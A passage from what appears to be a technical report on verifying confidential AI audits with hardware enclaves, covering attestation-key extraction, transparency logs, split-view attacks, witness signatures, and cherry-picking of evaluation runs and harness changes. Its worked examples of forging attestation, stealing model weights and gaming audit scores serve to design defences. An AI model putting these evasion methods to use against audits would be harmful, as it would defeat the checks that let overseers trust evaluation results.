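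The attack works because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so the attacker can recognise repeated values and gradually work out a key. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newer chips, keeps the host's software from reading the encrypted memory. It did not prevent the attack, because the device reads the traffic from the wires.

Someone who has extracted an attestation key can sign a report with any measurements, including the ones the auditor expects. According to SecurityWeek, the extracted keys can also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The researchers showed that a machine could pass attestation while running its workload with no enclave protection. They also used the equipment to take secrets directly from a node of Secret Network, the blockchain mentioned earlier, so replacing the attestation keys would not solve the whole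 problem. In an audit, the equivalent would be extracting the key that protects the questions or the weights.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan any mitigations, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is designed to prevent. Intel also published an advisory. AMD's position is reasonable for a customer who mainly worries about other customers or a careless administrator. It is less reassuring in an audit, where one of the parties may own the building and have physical access to the server.

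Security advice can become outdated quickly. In their final report of August 2025, Hess and colleagues recommended AMD's Genoa chips or later ones, because the published low-cost attacks affected older generations. Two months later, TEE.fail weakened this advice because it works on DDR5 memory, which Genoa servers use, though Genoa still avoids the older attacks. The 2026 work on Milan chips, described earlier, removed the need for physical access on that generation.

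No check of the report itself can detect a forgery made with a valid key, so the remaining defences are physical. Hess and colleagues suggest locked enclosures with numbered seals, and switches that cut the power when someone opens the case, which erases keys held only in memory. Imamura recommends that a neutral company host the build machine, and this makes just as much sense for the machine that runs the evaluation. The Gemini pilot had no neutral host, since it tested Google's model on TDX machines in Google's cloud. There is no sign that Google tampered with anything, but the attestation report could not have ruled out tampering.

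### The dispute over relying on enclaves

TEE.fail shows that a host with the right equipment can extract keys without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues therefore overstate the security of enclaves when they argue that an enclave is secure unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, and that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

However, their case for using enclaves in audits does not depend on these claims. One forgotten log file is enough to leak the questions if only a contract protects them, whereas leaking them from an enclave takes a deliberate attack with a device attached to the server. Trail of Bits is also favourable to the basic idea, and describes the WhatsApp flaws as failures of implementation.

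In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers whether enclaves could also verify an international agreement to restrict AI. She wrote the essay as a technical governance fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, but it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views. She shares many of these reservations about unmeasured inputs, changes after launch and physical attacks, but considers most security problems fixable and expects commercial demand for private AI services to pay for much of the work.

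Two of her objections are harder to answer. Anyone who holds a chip maker's certification keys could produce valid reports without a chip, and a government might compel a domestic company to produce them. An operator could also run a second virtual machine that nobody monitors. In her example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs secretly diverts 1 percent of its capacity. At 10^15 operations per second per GPU, the diverted capacity would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in roughly 100 days.

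How serious these objections are depends on what the parties want to verify.

| Objection | In a single audit | In a treaty between states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The measurement omits some inputs | The parties can trace everything the host supplies and test bad values | Inspectors must do the same for every approved system |
| Software changes after launch | Read-only disks and a separate harness help, but don't prove what memory contains | The same limits apply for months or years |
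| The operator relays another machine's report | The nonce and public key prevent this unless someone has stolen the enclave's connection key, so the report should also cover the handshake; only the chip's identity shows which machine signed it | The same checks apply, and inspectors must also know which chips to expect |
| Someone with physical access forges a report | A neutral host reduces the risk | The inspected state controls the building |
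| The chip maker misuses its keys | The maker probably has little motive | A state may have power over the maker |
| The operator runs a second, unmonitored machine | The secrets stay safe, but customers may get a different model | Inspectors need other evidence, such as power use and network traffic |

In the longer term, Gloria Z favours open chip designs, which outsiders could inspect as they now inspect open-source software. Several projects already publish designs for security components. However, an open design would not show that the factory had followed it. The same problem led Kütt and Glaser to choose a 1975 processor for their warhead detector.

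## Public logs of enclave images and the problem of split views

The checks described so far work only for the developer and the auditor, who compare the attestation report with a hash they already know. A transparency log would let others repeat the check, such as a regulator or a customer who reads the score months later. The log is a public, append-only record, so readers can detect any attempt to remove or change an entry. For each audit, the developer and the auditor would both sign a log entry containing the attestation report and the hashes of the source code and the enclave image.

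The signatures also help in later disputes. If the developer claims after a bad score that it never approved the harness, the auditor can point to a public log entry that the developer signed. The auditor also can't quietly change its account of what ran.

A log also protects people who can't examine software themselves. Users of Kettle, the attested build system, check a build machine against a list of acceptable measurements, and Arko and Asad suggest that users could get this list from a third party. That third party could send one user a list that includes the measurement of an image made to steal that user's data. The user's software would accept the image, and nobody else would see the list. If the software accepts only images in a public log, the attacker has to publish the image's hash where everyone can find it.

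A log makes malicious code discoverable but does not prevent it from running, because the operator can log the hash of a malicious image too. Somebody still has to notice the entry, get the source code and rebuild the image, and by then the weights may have been stolen. A log also doesn't help against forged attestation reports, because a forger would use the measurement of an approved image.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

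To check that an image is in a log, a reader could download the whole log, but the hashes alone of a million entries take up 32 megabytes. Most logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. (Kettle does the same with the inputs to a build.)

The toy hash function from the section on measured launch (join two numbers, divide by 7,919, keep the remainder) is enough to build a small tree. The log contains the agreed image, which has the measurement 3102, and three unrelated images.

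```
                      6198              root of eight entries
                  /          \
              3764            5205      covers four later entries
           /        \
       7577          2756
      /    \        /    \
   5128    3102  6480    3933
```

Joining 5128 and 3102 in the bottom row gives 51283102, which leaves a remainder of 7577. The other pair leaves 2756. Joining these two remainders gives 75772756, which leaves 3764, the root of the four-entry log. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes the result as a checkpoint.

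An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that 3102 is included, the operator supplies 5128 and 2756. The reader calculates 7577 and then 3764, and compares 3764 with the root in the checkpoint. With a secure hash function, nobody could find numbers that lead to the same root from an entry that isn't in the log.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels, so a proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for a log with a billion entries contains 30 hashes.

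A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. When the log grows from four entries to eight, the operator gives the reader one new hash, 5205. The reader combines it with the old root, 3764, and gets the new root, 6198. If the operator had altered any of the first four entries, the left half of the tree would have a different hash and the result would not match the new root. The proof needs a few more hashes when the old log doesn't fill exactly half of the new tree.

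### From web certificates to enclave images

Engineers developed this kind of log for the web. Browsers rely on hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, to certify that a cryptographic key belongs to a website. If one of them issues a false certificate, an attacker can impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency requires the authorities to record their certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can look for certificates it never requested. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites Symantec, an authority whose rogue certificates appeared in the logs.

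All major browsers now support the system, but they accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate, which is weaker than an inclusion proof. The log returns this promise when an authority submits the certificate, and the deadline for adding it is typically 24 hours. Treitz found no browser that checks whether the certificate was added. One reason is that asking about a certificate would reveal which site the user is visiting. A dishonest log operator could therefore sign the promise and never add the certificate. To detect this, Google collects some of these promises from Chrome users who have opted in and checks them against the logs.

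The certificate logs are well maintained. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* describes replacing its older logs with a newer design that stores the log as plain files. But these logs accept only certificates, so an audit needs a different log.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a log called Rekor that accepts the signed hash of any file, so it could already record that of an enclave image. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announces the general release of a redesigned version, whose first public log dates from October 2025. The new version takes a few seconds to add an entry and then returns an inclusion proof, which is better for an audit than a promise to add the entry later. The parties have to keep that proof, because Sigstore discourages asking for one later and plans to shut down each log after opening its successor. They must also store the attestation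 report themselves, since the new version keeps only a record of it.

For more general purposes, the Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Its architecture, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), became a proposed standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement about a product, and a log adds the statement and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone can check the receipt offline. The statement can be about almost anything, including a build, a code review or a test result.

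Two features of SCITT would be useful in an audit. The parties can log the hash of a secret document, such as a review of the developer's inference code, without logging the document itself. If a court later orders the developer to hand over the document, the court can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. The parties can also register the same statement with several logs and attach all the receipts. The standard warns that someone who compares the hashes in a log with related databases could learn the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its software.

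The design closest to an audit's needs is the Code Transparency Service, which Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2023 specifically for enclaves. According to Imamura, it records signed claims about source releases, builds, policies, reviews and deployed programs, so it could hold the evidence for nearly every link in the chain. Imamura suggests publishing build and audit certificates there. Two of the service's designers, Delignat-Lavaud and Fournet, later co-wrote the SCITT standard, and SCITT's receipts work much like the service's. An organisation that wants such a log for AI audits would therefore do better to build on the standard than to invent its own format.

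### How a split view works

All these proofs assume that everyone sees the same log. An operator can break this assumption by keeping two histories and showing each to different readers.

Suppose the company that hosts the enclave also operates the log, and wants to steal the weights. It has built an image, with the measurement 6366, that copies the weights to another machine. The developer has not calculated its own reference value. Its software accepts any image in the public log, because the developer assumes outside experts would have reported a bad one.

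1. The operator prepares two logs with four entries each. The second entry is 3102 in one log and 6366 in the other, and the rest are identical.
2. It shows the log with 3102 to the auditor and the public, and connects the auditor to an enclave running the agreed image.
3. It connects the developer to another enclave, which runs the special image, and shows the developer the log with 6366.
4. The developer checks the inclusion proof. From 5128 and 6366 it calculates 2922, and from 2922 and 2756 it calculates 1646. This is the root in the checkpoint it received, so it sends the weights.
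5. The operator later adds the same four entries to both logs and sends both readers a consistency proof, which also verifies.

| | Auditor and public | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second entry | 3102 | 6366 |
| Inclusion proof | 5128, 2756 | 5128, 2756 |
| Root of four entries | 3764 | 1646 |
| Consistency proof | 5205 | 5205 |
| Root of eight entries | 6198 | 1604 |

Both readers even receive the same proofs. The developer can't detect the fraud by checking more carefully, because every calculation starts from an entry or a root in the developer's version of the log and ends at another root in that version. None of the calculations uses the auditor's root, 3764. According to Treitz, append-only proofs show that a log is consistent with a reader's own earlier views of it, but not with anyone else's.

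A log can present a split view even if its operator is honest. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) points out that a thief with the log's signing key can show a false history to selected victims without the operator's knowledge. To attack a website's visitors this way, an attacker would need to obtain the keys of one certificate authority and two logs, or force their owners to sign.

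A developer that calculates its own reference value would expect 3102 and reject the special image, whatever the log contained. Split views therefore mainly endanger those who rely on the log, such as customers, regulators and smaller developers who can't rebuild the image.

After the attack, the operator can never merge the two histories, because with a secure hash function no consistency proof can lead from 1646 to 6198. It has to keep the developer on the false history forever, and a single comparison between the developer's checkpoint and anybody else's will expose the attack. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) notes that the signatures also show who is to blame. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries and different roots prove that somebody used the operator's key to sign both.

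### Comparing checkpoints and monitoring entries

The two parties to an audit can guard against a split view by reading their checkpoints to each other over the phone, or over any other channel that the operator doesn't control. If both logs have four entries but one root is 3764 and the other 1646, they stop before sending anything. If one party's log is longer, they ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints.

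Comparing checkpoints is much harder when there are thousands of readers who don't know each other. Engineers have proposed that readers' software exchange checkpoints automatically, a method called gossip. But *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that direct communication between users is difficult to implement and does not scale. Gossip also detects a split view only after the operator has created it, which may be too late to protect the weights.

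Treitz analysed these defences with an automated proof tool to check whether the system could always identify whoever was responsible for a false certificate. Basic Certificate Transparency could do this only if the log was honest. Adding Google's checks on promises removed that requirement, but adding gossip did not. If a log signs a promise to include an entry and then leaves it out of its only history, gossip cannot reveal the omission because everyone has the same root.

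Monitors are programs that read every entry in a log. For websites, commercial monitors alert the owner of a domain name when a new certificate for it appears, and the owner decides whether it is legitimate. A monitor for AI audits could alert a developer to entries that use its name. It could also rebuild each image from public source code and report any whose measurement does not match the logged one. The log is of little use unless someone monitors it. Trail of Bits helped write the monitor that Sigstore offers for Rekor.

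But a monitor reads only the history the operator shows it. In the example, it would find 3102 and report no problem. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* concluded that communication between monitors and auditors would not protect users of software updates, because the user has to find out whether everyone else sees the same tree.

Requiring entries in several logs makes a split-view attack harder if the logs have different operators. Browsers already require at least two operators to promise to log each certificate. The requirement achieves much less when one organisation runs both logs, as in the software-update system that the 2017 paper describes. The reader's software must also refuse to proceed unless it can check every required log. Otherwise, the attacker can take one log offline and present a split view of the other.

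Independent copies would help people investigate old audits, but somebody has to pay for them. Boneff (2026), in *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*, announced that Google was shutting down its copies of other organisations' certificate logs. The Internet Archive now has the old ones, and operators can archive their own logs wherever they like. For AI audits, it would be safer for a regulator or university to keep a copy, since an operator that wanted to hide an entry would be unlikely to preserve it.

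### Witness signatures

Witnesses can prevent a split view, not just detect it. A witness is an independent party that stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new log extends the old one, then signs the new checkpoint. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

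In the example, a witness that has signed the root 3764 for four entries will refuse to sign 1646 for four entries. It will also refuse to sign 1604 for eight entries, because no proof connects that root to 3764. The operator can show the developer a properly signed false history only if enough witnesses either cheat or have never signed the public history.

The number of witnesses who must cheat depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers require seven signatures. If seven witnesses have signed the public history, only three have not. The false history also needs seven signatures, so at least four witnesses must sign both. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, at least k − (n − k) = 2k − n witnesses must sign both histories. An honest witness never does this, so the attacker has to corrupt or hack at least that many.

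| Signatures required (of 10) | Witnesses that must sign both histories | Witnesses that can be offline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Requiring all ten signatures gives the best security, but a single broken server would then stop the log. Seven is a sensible compromise, since the log can keep running if three witnesses fail, and three cheating witnesses can't create a split view. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust"* describes the same proportions on a larger scale, with more than 3,000 witnesses, of which any 1,000 could conspire without being able to create a split view.

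The formula assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. If the auditor's software accepts signatures from ten witnesses and the developer's software accepts them from ten others, each history can receive seven signatures without any witness breaking the rules. An auditor and a developer who use a log should therefore agree on the list when they agree on the code.

The witnesses must also be independent of each other. Ten witnesses run by one company are little better than one. A witness that loses its record of what it has signed is also dangerous, since it may sign a second history that conflicts with the first. Witnesses check only that the log is growing properly, so they will sign a checkpoint that includes a malicious image.

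### Who runs witnesses

Few reliable witnesses exist, even though running one takes few resources. A witness stores only one checkpoint for each log, doesn't need to read the entries, and can serve many logs.

Google's TrustFabric team lists one witness for development and one for staging, the final stage of testing before general use. It runs both on a best-effort basis and says its production witness is still in preparation. The team says it may reset the development witness or change its keys without notice, so nobody should rely on it.

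IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* also lists a testing witness and a staging witness, both provided as a courtesy. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a third organisation's staging witness and warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs". Geomys monitors the server, but an outage won't page anyone. The ArmoredWitness network has more witnesses, but transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* acknowledges that TrustFabric is behind all of them and that the network needs more independent operators.

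If a log relied only on the Google, IPng and Geomys witnesses, with one vote each, and readers required two of the three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough for a split view. If readers required all three, the log would stop whenever one of these test servers failed.

It is less clear whether Rekor has independent witnesses. Sigstore announced that witnesses would come "soon", and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* now lists witnessing as an integrated feature. The feature's presence in the software does not show that independent organisations are signing the public log's checkpoints, so an auditor should check the signatures on a current checkpoint before relying on it. The SCITT standard requires logs to show everyone the same history but leaves the method to whoever builds the log, so a log can follow the SCITT format without having witnesses.

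The AI field could fill this gap for its own audits fairly easily. Government AI institutes, evaluators such as METR, universities and rival developers could each run a witness. Rivals would make especially good witnesses because they have no reason to help each other cheat. Until such witnesses exist, the parties to an audit should compare checkpoints directly, and outsiders should treat the log as strong evidence only if they trust its operator.

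### Publishing only the best result

An accurate log of genuine certificates can still mislead if the developer chooses what goes into it. Imamura warns that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones.

A developer can get a misleadingly good result just by repeating the same test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 5 percent of questions, and a test contains 200 questions drawn at random from a large pool. The expected number of failures is ten, but a single run has about a 6 percent chance of producing five or fewer, which would suggest a failure rate of at most 2.5 percent. If the developer runs the test twenty times with fresh questions, the chance that at least one run looks this good rises to about 72 percent. The developer can then publish that run and leave the others unreported.

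Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the result specify the audit configuration in advance instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. This stops the developer from trying several tests and picking the easiest, but not from repeating the specified test. Fixing the questions and removing randomness from the model's answers would make repeated runs give nearly the same score, although the developer could still try many slightly different versions of the model.

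A better solution is to log each run before anyone knows its result, much as medical researchers register a clinical trial before it begins. The enclave could enforce this:

1. The parties log a start entry with a run number, the developer's name and the hashes of the harness, questions, weights and settings. Both sign it.
2. The enclave checks the inclusion proof and the witness signatures, and refuses to run the test without them. The measured image contains the log's public key and the list of witnesses, so the host can't substitute its own.
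3. The harness runs, and the enclave signs the score together with the hash of the start entry.
4. The parties log the signed score. If the run crashed or somebody stopped it, they log that instead.

Anyone can then count the developer's start entries and look for missing results. If a developer advertises one excellent score but the log contains twenty start entries, a reader knows to ask about the other nineteen. The start entries also record runs that the developer abandoned, which a log of only final results, such as the one in the prototype of Schnabl and colleagues, would omit.

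The second step needs witnesses because an operator can publish selectively by presenting a split view. Without witnesses, the operator could show the enclave a history that includes all twenty start entries and show the public a history that includes only the best run's entry.

The auditor also has to cooperate by sending its questions only to enclaves that have logged a start entry, so that the developer can't secretly practise on the real test. Even then, the developer can write similar questions and train the model on its own machines until it does well on them, without logging anything. An auditor that wants repeat business might also give the developer its questions privately. If the benchmark is public, the developer can practise on the real questions without anyone's help.

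The developer could also log some of its attempts under a subsidiary's name or in a log that nobody watches. Birkholz and colleagues note that issuers can submit some statements and withhold others, and advise readers to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a log they trust. For AI audits, a regulator could go further and name a single log, so that a score counts only if its start entry is there.

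Testing many versions of a model is the hardest case to judge. A developer might log start entries for twenty versions, each with a different hash, and release the one with the best score. The hashes would not show how much the versions differ. Twenty entries may mean that the developer kept testing versions until one scored well by chance, or that it found a safety problem and fixed it over several months, which is what audits are supposed to encourage. Before releasing the chosen version, the developer could remove much of the doubt by having the auditor test it once more with new questions.

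Developers will probably object that start entries reveal the existence and timing of unreleased models. They could replace the hash of the weights with a hash of the weights combined with a secret random number, and reveal the number when they publish the score. This keeps outsiders from recognising the same model in different entries. But the developer's name has to stay visible so that others can count its runs, which means competitors would still learn how often it tests.

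## Updating the evaluation after the code has been agreed

Every check in the chain compares the enclave with one agreed version of the code. If the auditor corrects even a spelling mistake in the harness, the image gets a new measurement, and both parties should refuse to send their secrets. But evaluations often need corrections, and some corrections change the results considerably. The developer and the auditor therefore need a rule for changing the code that prevents either of them from introducing a dishonest version.

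### Corrections that changed the results

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. (The length of a task is the time a skilled person would need for it.) METR runs the model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's software wrongly penalised steep curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing this lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. The strongest models fail few of METR's tasks, and a curve that is too flat reaches 50 percent success at a longer task length.

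It can be hard to predict from the code how a change will affect the score. In one test, METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and replaced every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Someone who could choose among such corrections after seeing the score could change it substantially, even if each correction was defensible. The parties should approve a correction before they know its effect or, if an odd score led them to the error, publish the results from both versions.

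METR could apply its fix without rerunning any model, because it had kept the result of every attempt. An enclave that releases only a final score and deletes the rest would have to repeat the whole test. It would be better to give the auditor the pass or fail result for each question and do the curve fitting outside the enclave with public code.

Faulty questions can matter even more than faulty analysis. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly private mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of the problems and assumed 10 percent to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected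 version a month later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of the models stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted those problems. An auditor's secret questions probably get less scrutiny, and the developer can't point out mistakes in questions it never sees. Those running an enclave audit should therefore expect to correct its questions as well as its code.

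The harness can also change a score drastically when the questions stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has a standard harness in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. A second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores of one model on both:

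| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had asked for this kind of change. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI argued that its products use these settings, so a test without them is a poor measure of real use. The proposal was in the company's interest and may also have been right. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

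In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer usually benefits from a low score. A harness that throws away the model's reasoning makes the model look less capable and therefore safer, so the developer may be slow to agree to a better one. Its refusal would look like ordinary caution about changing approved code.

A change of harness doesn't always have such a large effect. In January, METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, on the same tasks, the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. But these estimates are very uncertain, and three models that METR also ran on its new, larger set of tasks got nearly identical results in both systems. METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates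 to random variation and to changes in the tasks, of which it added 73, removed 15 and updated 53.

Readers need to know which version of the harness produced a score. News reports widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. A signed result that includes the hash of the harness would at least let a careful reader notice the difference.

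### How often a popular harness changes

The release list in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows 116 releases of Inspect in the year to September 26, about one every three days. The institute's changelog had reached version 0.3.287 by October 31.

Staying on one release of Inspect doesn't freeze the whole program, because Inspect needs 41 other packages and doesn't fix any of them to a single version. The parties can easily pin Inspect itself, since the UK AI Security Institute publishes the installable file for version 0.3.226 on the Python package index, with a SHA-256 hash beginning bd483ebf. They have to pin the other packages too, and could do so by writing a lockfile, a list of exact versions, for their own image. The project publishes a lockfile, but it is for people who work on Inspect itself.

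Most releases contain nothing that matters to a particular audit, but the ones that do are hard to recognise, and version numbers are a poor guide. Software projects usually call a release a "patch" if it only repairs bugs. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, which governs a large collection of tests for Inspect, classes repairs to the scoring code and to how questions are loaded as patches. Such repairs can easily change a score, so a rule that accepts every patch automatically would let through the changes that the parties care about most.

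Inspect Evals has a better signal for changes to individual tests. Its *Task Versioning* gives each test a number and a letter, such as 2-C. The number goes up when new results may no longer be comparable with old ones, and the letter goes up when the way of calling the test changes. This helps when the parties trust each other, but the test's maintainer decides whether a change deserves a new number, so in an audit the other party still has to look at the change itself.

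### Five rules for permitting changes

| Rule | What can change without new joint approval | What a dishonest party could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept one exact hash | Nothing | Refuse or delay a correction that would hurt its interests |
| Accept anything signed with a named key | Everything | Sign a rigged or leaking program, if it holds the key |
| Fix the engine and treat tests as data | Questions, answer key and marking instructions | Substitute easier or harder questions |
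| Release keys only after both parties vote | Nothing | Approve its own changes, if it controls enough votes |
| Publish each change and wait for objections | Anything that nobody objects to in time | Hide a harmful change among harmless ones |

Requiring an exact hash match is the safest rule for a single audit, which may take only a few days. It causes problems when the same evaluation runs every week for a year, because either side can block a correction by delaying review indefinitely.

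A rule that accepts any program signed with a named key has the same weakness as the signer values described earlier, because the key holder can replace the program at will. The rule could work if a neutral organisation held the key, or if the enclave's software required a signature from each party, which amounts to a vote.

The parties can treat tests as data by agreeing on a small engine that reads questions from a file, sends them to the model and marks the answers. The auditor can then correct the file without changing the engine. The developer must be sure that the file can't contain code. This excludes an ordinary Inspect test, which is a Python program, so the auditor would have to put the test's questions into a plainer format. The developer should also check that the engine handles malformed files safely, because a hostile file might exploit a bug in the engine's file-reading code.

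Voting makes sense when an enclave service is used for months and keeps encrypted weights and questions in storage between runs. Microsoft's CCF, the shared-ledger framework mentioned earlier, has voting built in. The organisations behind a CCF network are its members. To introduce new software, a member proposes its measurement and the members cast signed votes, which the ledger records. The existing enclaves admit a new one and give it the network's keys only if its measurement is on the approved list. A script called the constitution counts the votes. Members can also replace the constitution by vote, so the parties have to make sure neither can replace it alone.

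dstack keeps its list of approved hashes in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. A key service gives out an application's keys only to enclaves whose code is on the list. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the people who approve changes could include core developers, security auditors and community representatives. In an AI audit, the composition of this group decides everything. If the contract requires two of three signatures and the developer's staff hold two, the auditor has no say.

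The parties also have to trust the key service. In the simpler of two versions that Zhou and colleagues describe, every server holds the same master key, so an attacker needs to break into only one. The other version splits the key so that an attacker has to break into several. For a single audit, the parties can do without such a service. Each keeps its own decryption key and releases it only to an enclave whose measurement it has approved, which gives both a veto without a blockchain.

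The last rule is to publish each change in a transparency log and accept it after, say, two weeks without an objection. This suits a service with thousands of users who can't all vote. But silence may just mean that nobody read the change. At Inspect's release pace, four or five versions would be waiting at any time, and a reviewer who has to read several at once will probably miss more. An urgent security fix can't wait two weeks, so the rule needs an emergency exception, which a dishonest party will claim for its own change.

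### One correction under two of the rules

Suppose one of the auditor's 1,000 multiple-choice questions has a blank second choice. The harness skips the blank, so the third choice moves from C to B. The answer key still lists C, so the harness marks the correct answer wrong. A recent fix to Inspect addresses this kind of problem by rejecting blank choices that shift the answer letters, according to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog.

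The auditor could change the harness to reject such questions. In the toy example from the section on measured launch, this would change the harness's hash from 7041 to 5519 and the measurement from 3102 to 1580. With a voting system like dstack's, the update would go as follows.

1. The auditor publishes the new version and submits 1580 to the contract.
2. The developer's staff read the lines that have changed, rebuild the image and confirm that they also get 1580. Both parties sign.
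3. The contract adds 1580 to its list of approved code.
4. The key service sees the new entry and starts to give the keys to enclaves that report 1580.
5. A new enclave starts with the corrected harness, gets the keys, decrypts the stored weights and questions, and repeats the test.

The upgrade that Zhou and colleagues describe ends about here, but the parties should also remove 3102 from the list. Otherwise, whoever operates the machine could keep running the old harness whenever its error worked in their favor. It makes sense to require both signatures to add a version but only one to remove it, since a party that discovers a leak shouldn't have to wait for the other's consent.

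If the questions are data, the auditor can repair the blank choice in the question file instead. The measurement stays at 3102, and the developer doesn't have to read or sign anything. The file's hash changes, and the enclave signs the new hash together with the new score. The correction may take a few minutes.

The developer now knows that the file has changed, but not whether the auditor corrected one question or replaced all 1,000. The auditor can show how many changed by giving the developer a separate hash for each question, with a secret random number added so that the developer can't guess the question from its hash. The hashes take up 32 kilobytes. If 999 hashes are the same as before, the auditor changed only one question.

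The corrected file fixes this question but not the flaw in the harness, which will also misgrade the next question that has a blank choice. An audit that treats tests as data therefore still needs a way to change the harness occasionally.

### What joint approval costs

In a 2024 pilot by Trask and colleagues, writing, approving and running a joint evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring and running it took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. If every update took that long, ten updates would require about 4 hours and 40 minutes of calls.

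| Updates | Number a year | Time on calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly | 12 | 5.6 hours |
| Weekly | 52 | 24 hours |
| Every release of Inspect | 116 | 54 hours |

These figures are per person on the call, for one trivial evaluation of a small public model with five questions. A serious review takes much longer. If a weekly update changes 600 lines, reading them at 300 lines an hour adds 104 hours a year. A developer that worked with ten auditors, each with its own harness, would need about 1,280 hours a year for calls and reading, well over half of one employee's working year. A frontier AI company can spare that time, but a small auditing organisation might struggle to do its share.

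The parties can save work by collecting changes and approving a new version only once a month or once a quarter, since an audit doesn't need a fix for a cloud service it never uses. They should still review each change separately.

Freezing the code for too long is also risky, because it can leave security flaws unfixed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog, a command that re-scores saved answers in older versions of Inspect could load a code file named in the saved log. An attacker might have used a malicious log to run their own program. Someone skimming the changelog for changes that affect scores could easily have missed this fix.

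### Updates that nobody chose

Sometimes a hardware flaw forces a change. The chip maker releases new firmware and revokes the old version, and the parties raise the minimum version they accept. In effect, they already accept any firmware that AMD, Intel or NVIDIA signs.

People rely on build and audit certificates for months, whereas a party that checks an attestation report just before sending its secrets doesn't need that report again. Imamura explains that a certificate from a revoked platform no longer passes verification, so its owner has to repeat the job on a repaired machine to get a new one. If a repeated build gives the same program, only the certificate changes. Otherwise, the new program will have a different measurement, and the developer must install it in place of the running one. In an audit, both parties would then have to approve the new measurement, even though the source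 code had not changed. This is a strong reason to make the developer's inference engine reproducible, even if an attested build would otherwise be enough.

A certificate for a model's score is harder to replace, because the enclave has to run the evaluation again with the same weights, harness and questions. The parties should therefore keep all three for as long as anyone relies on the score.

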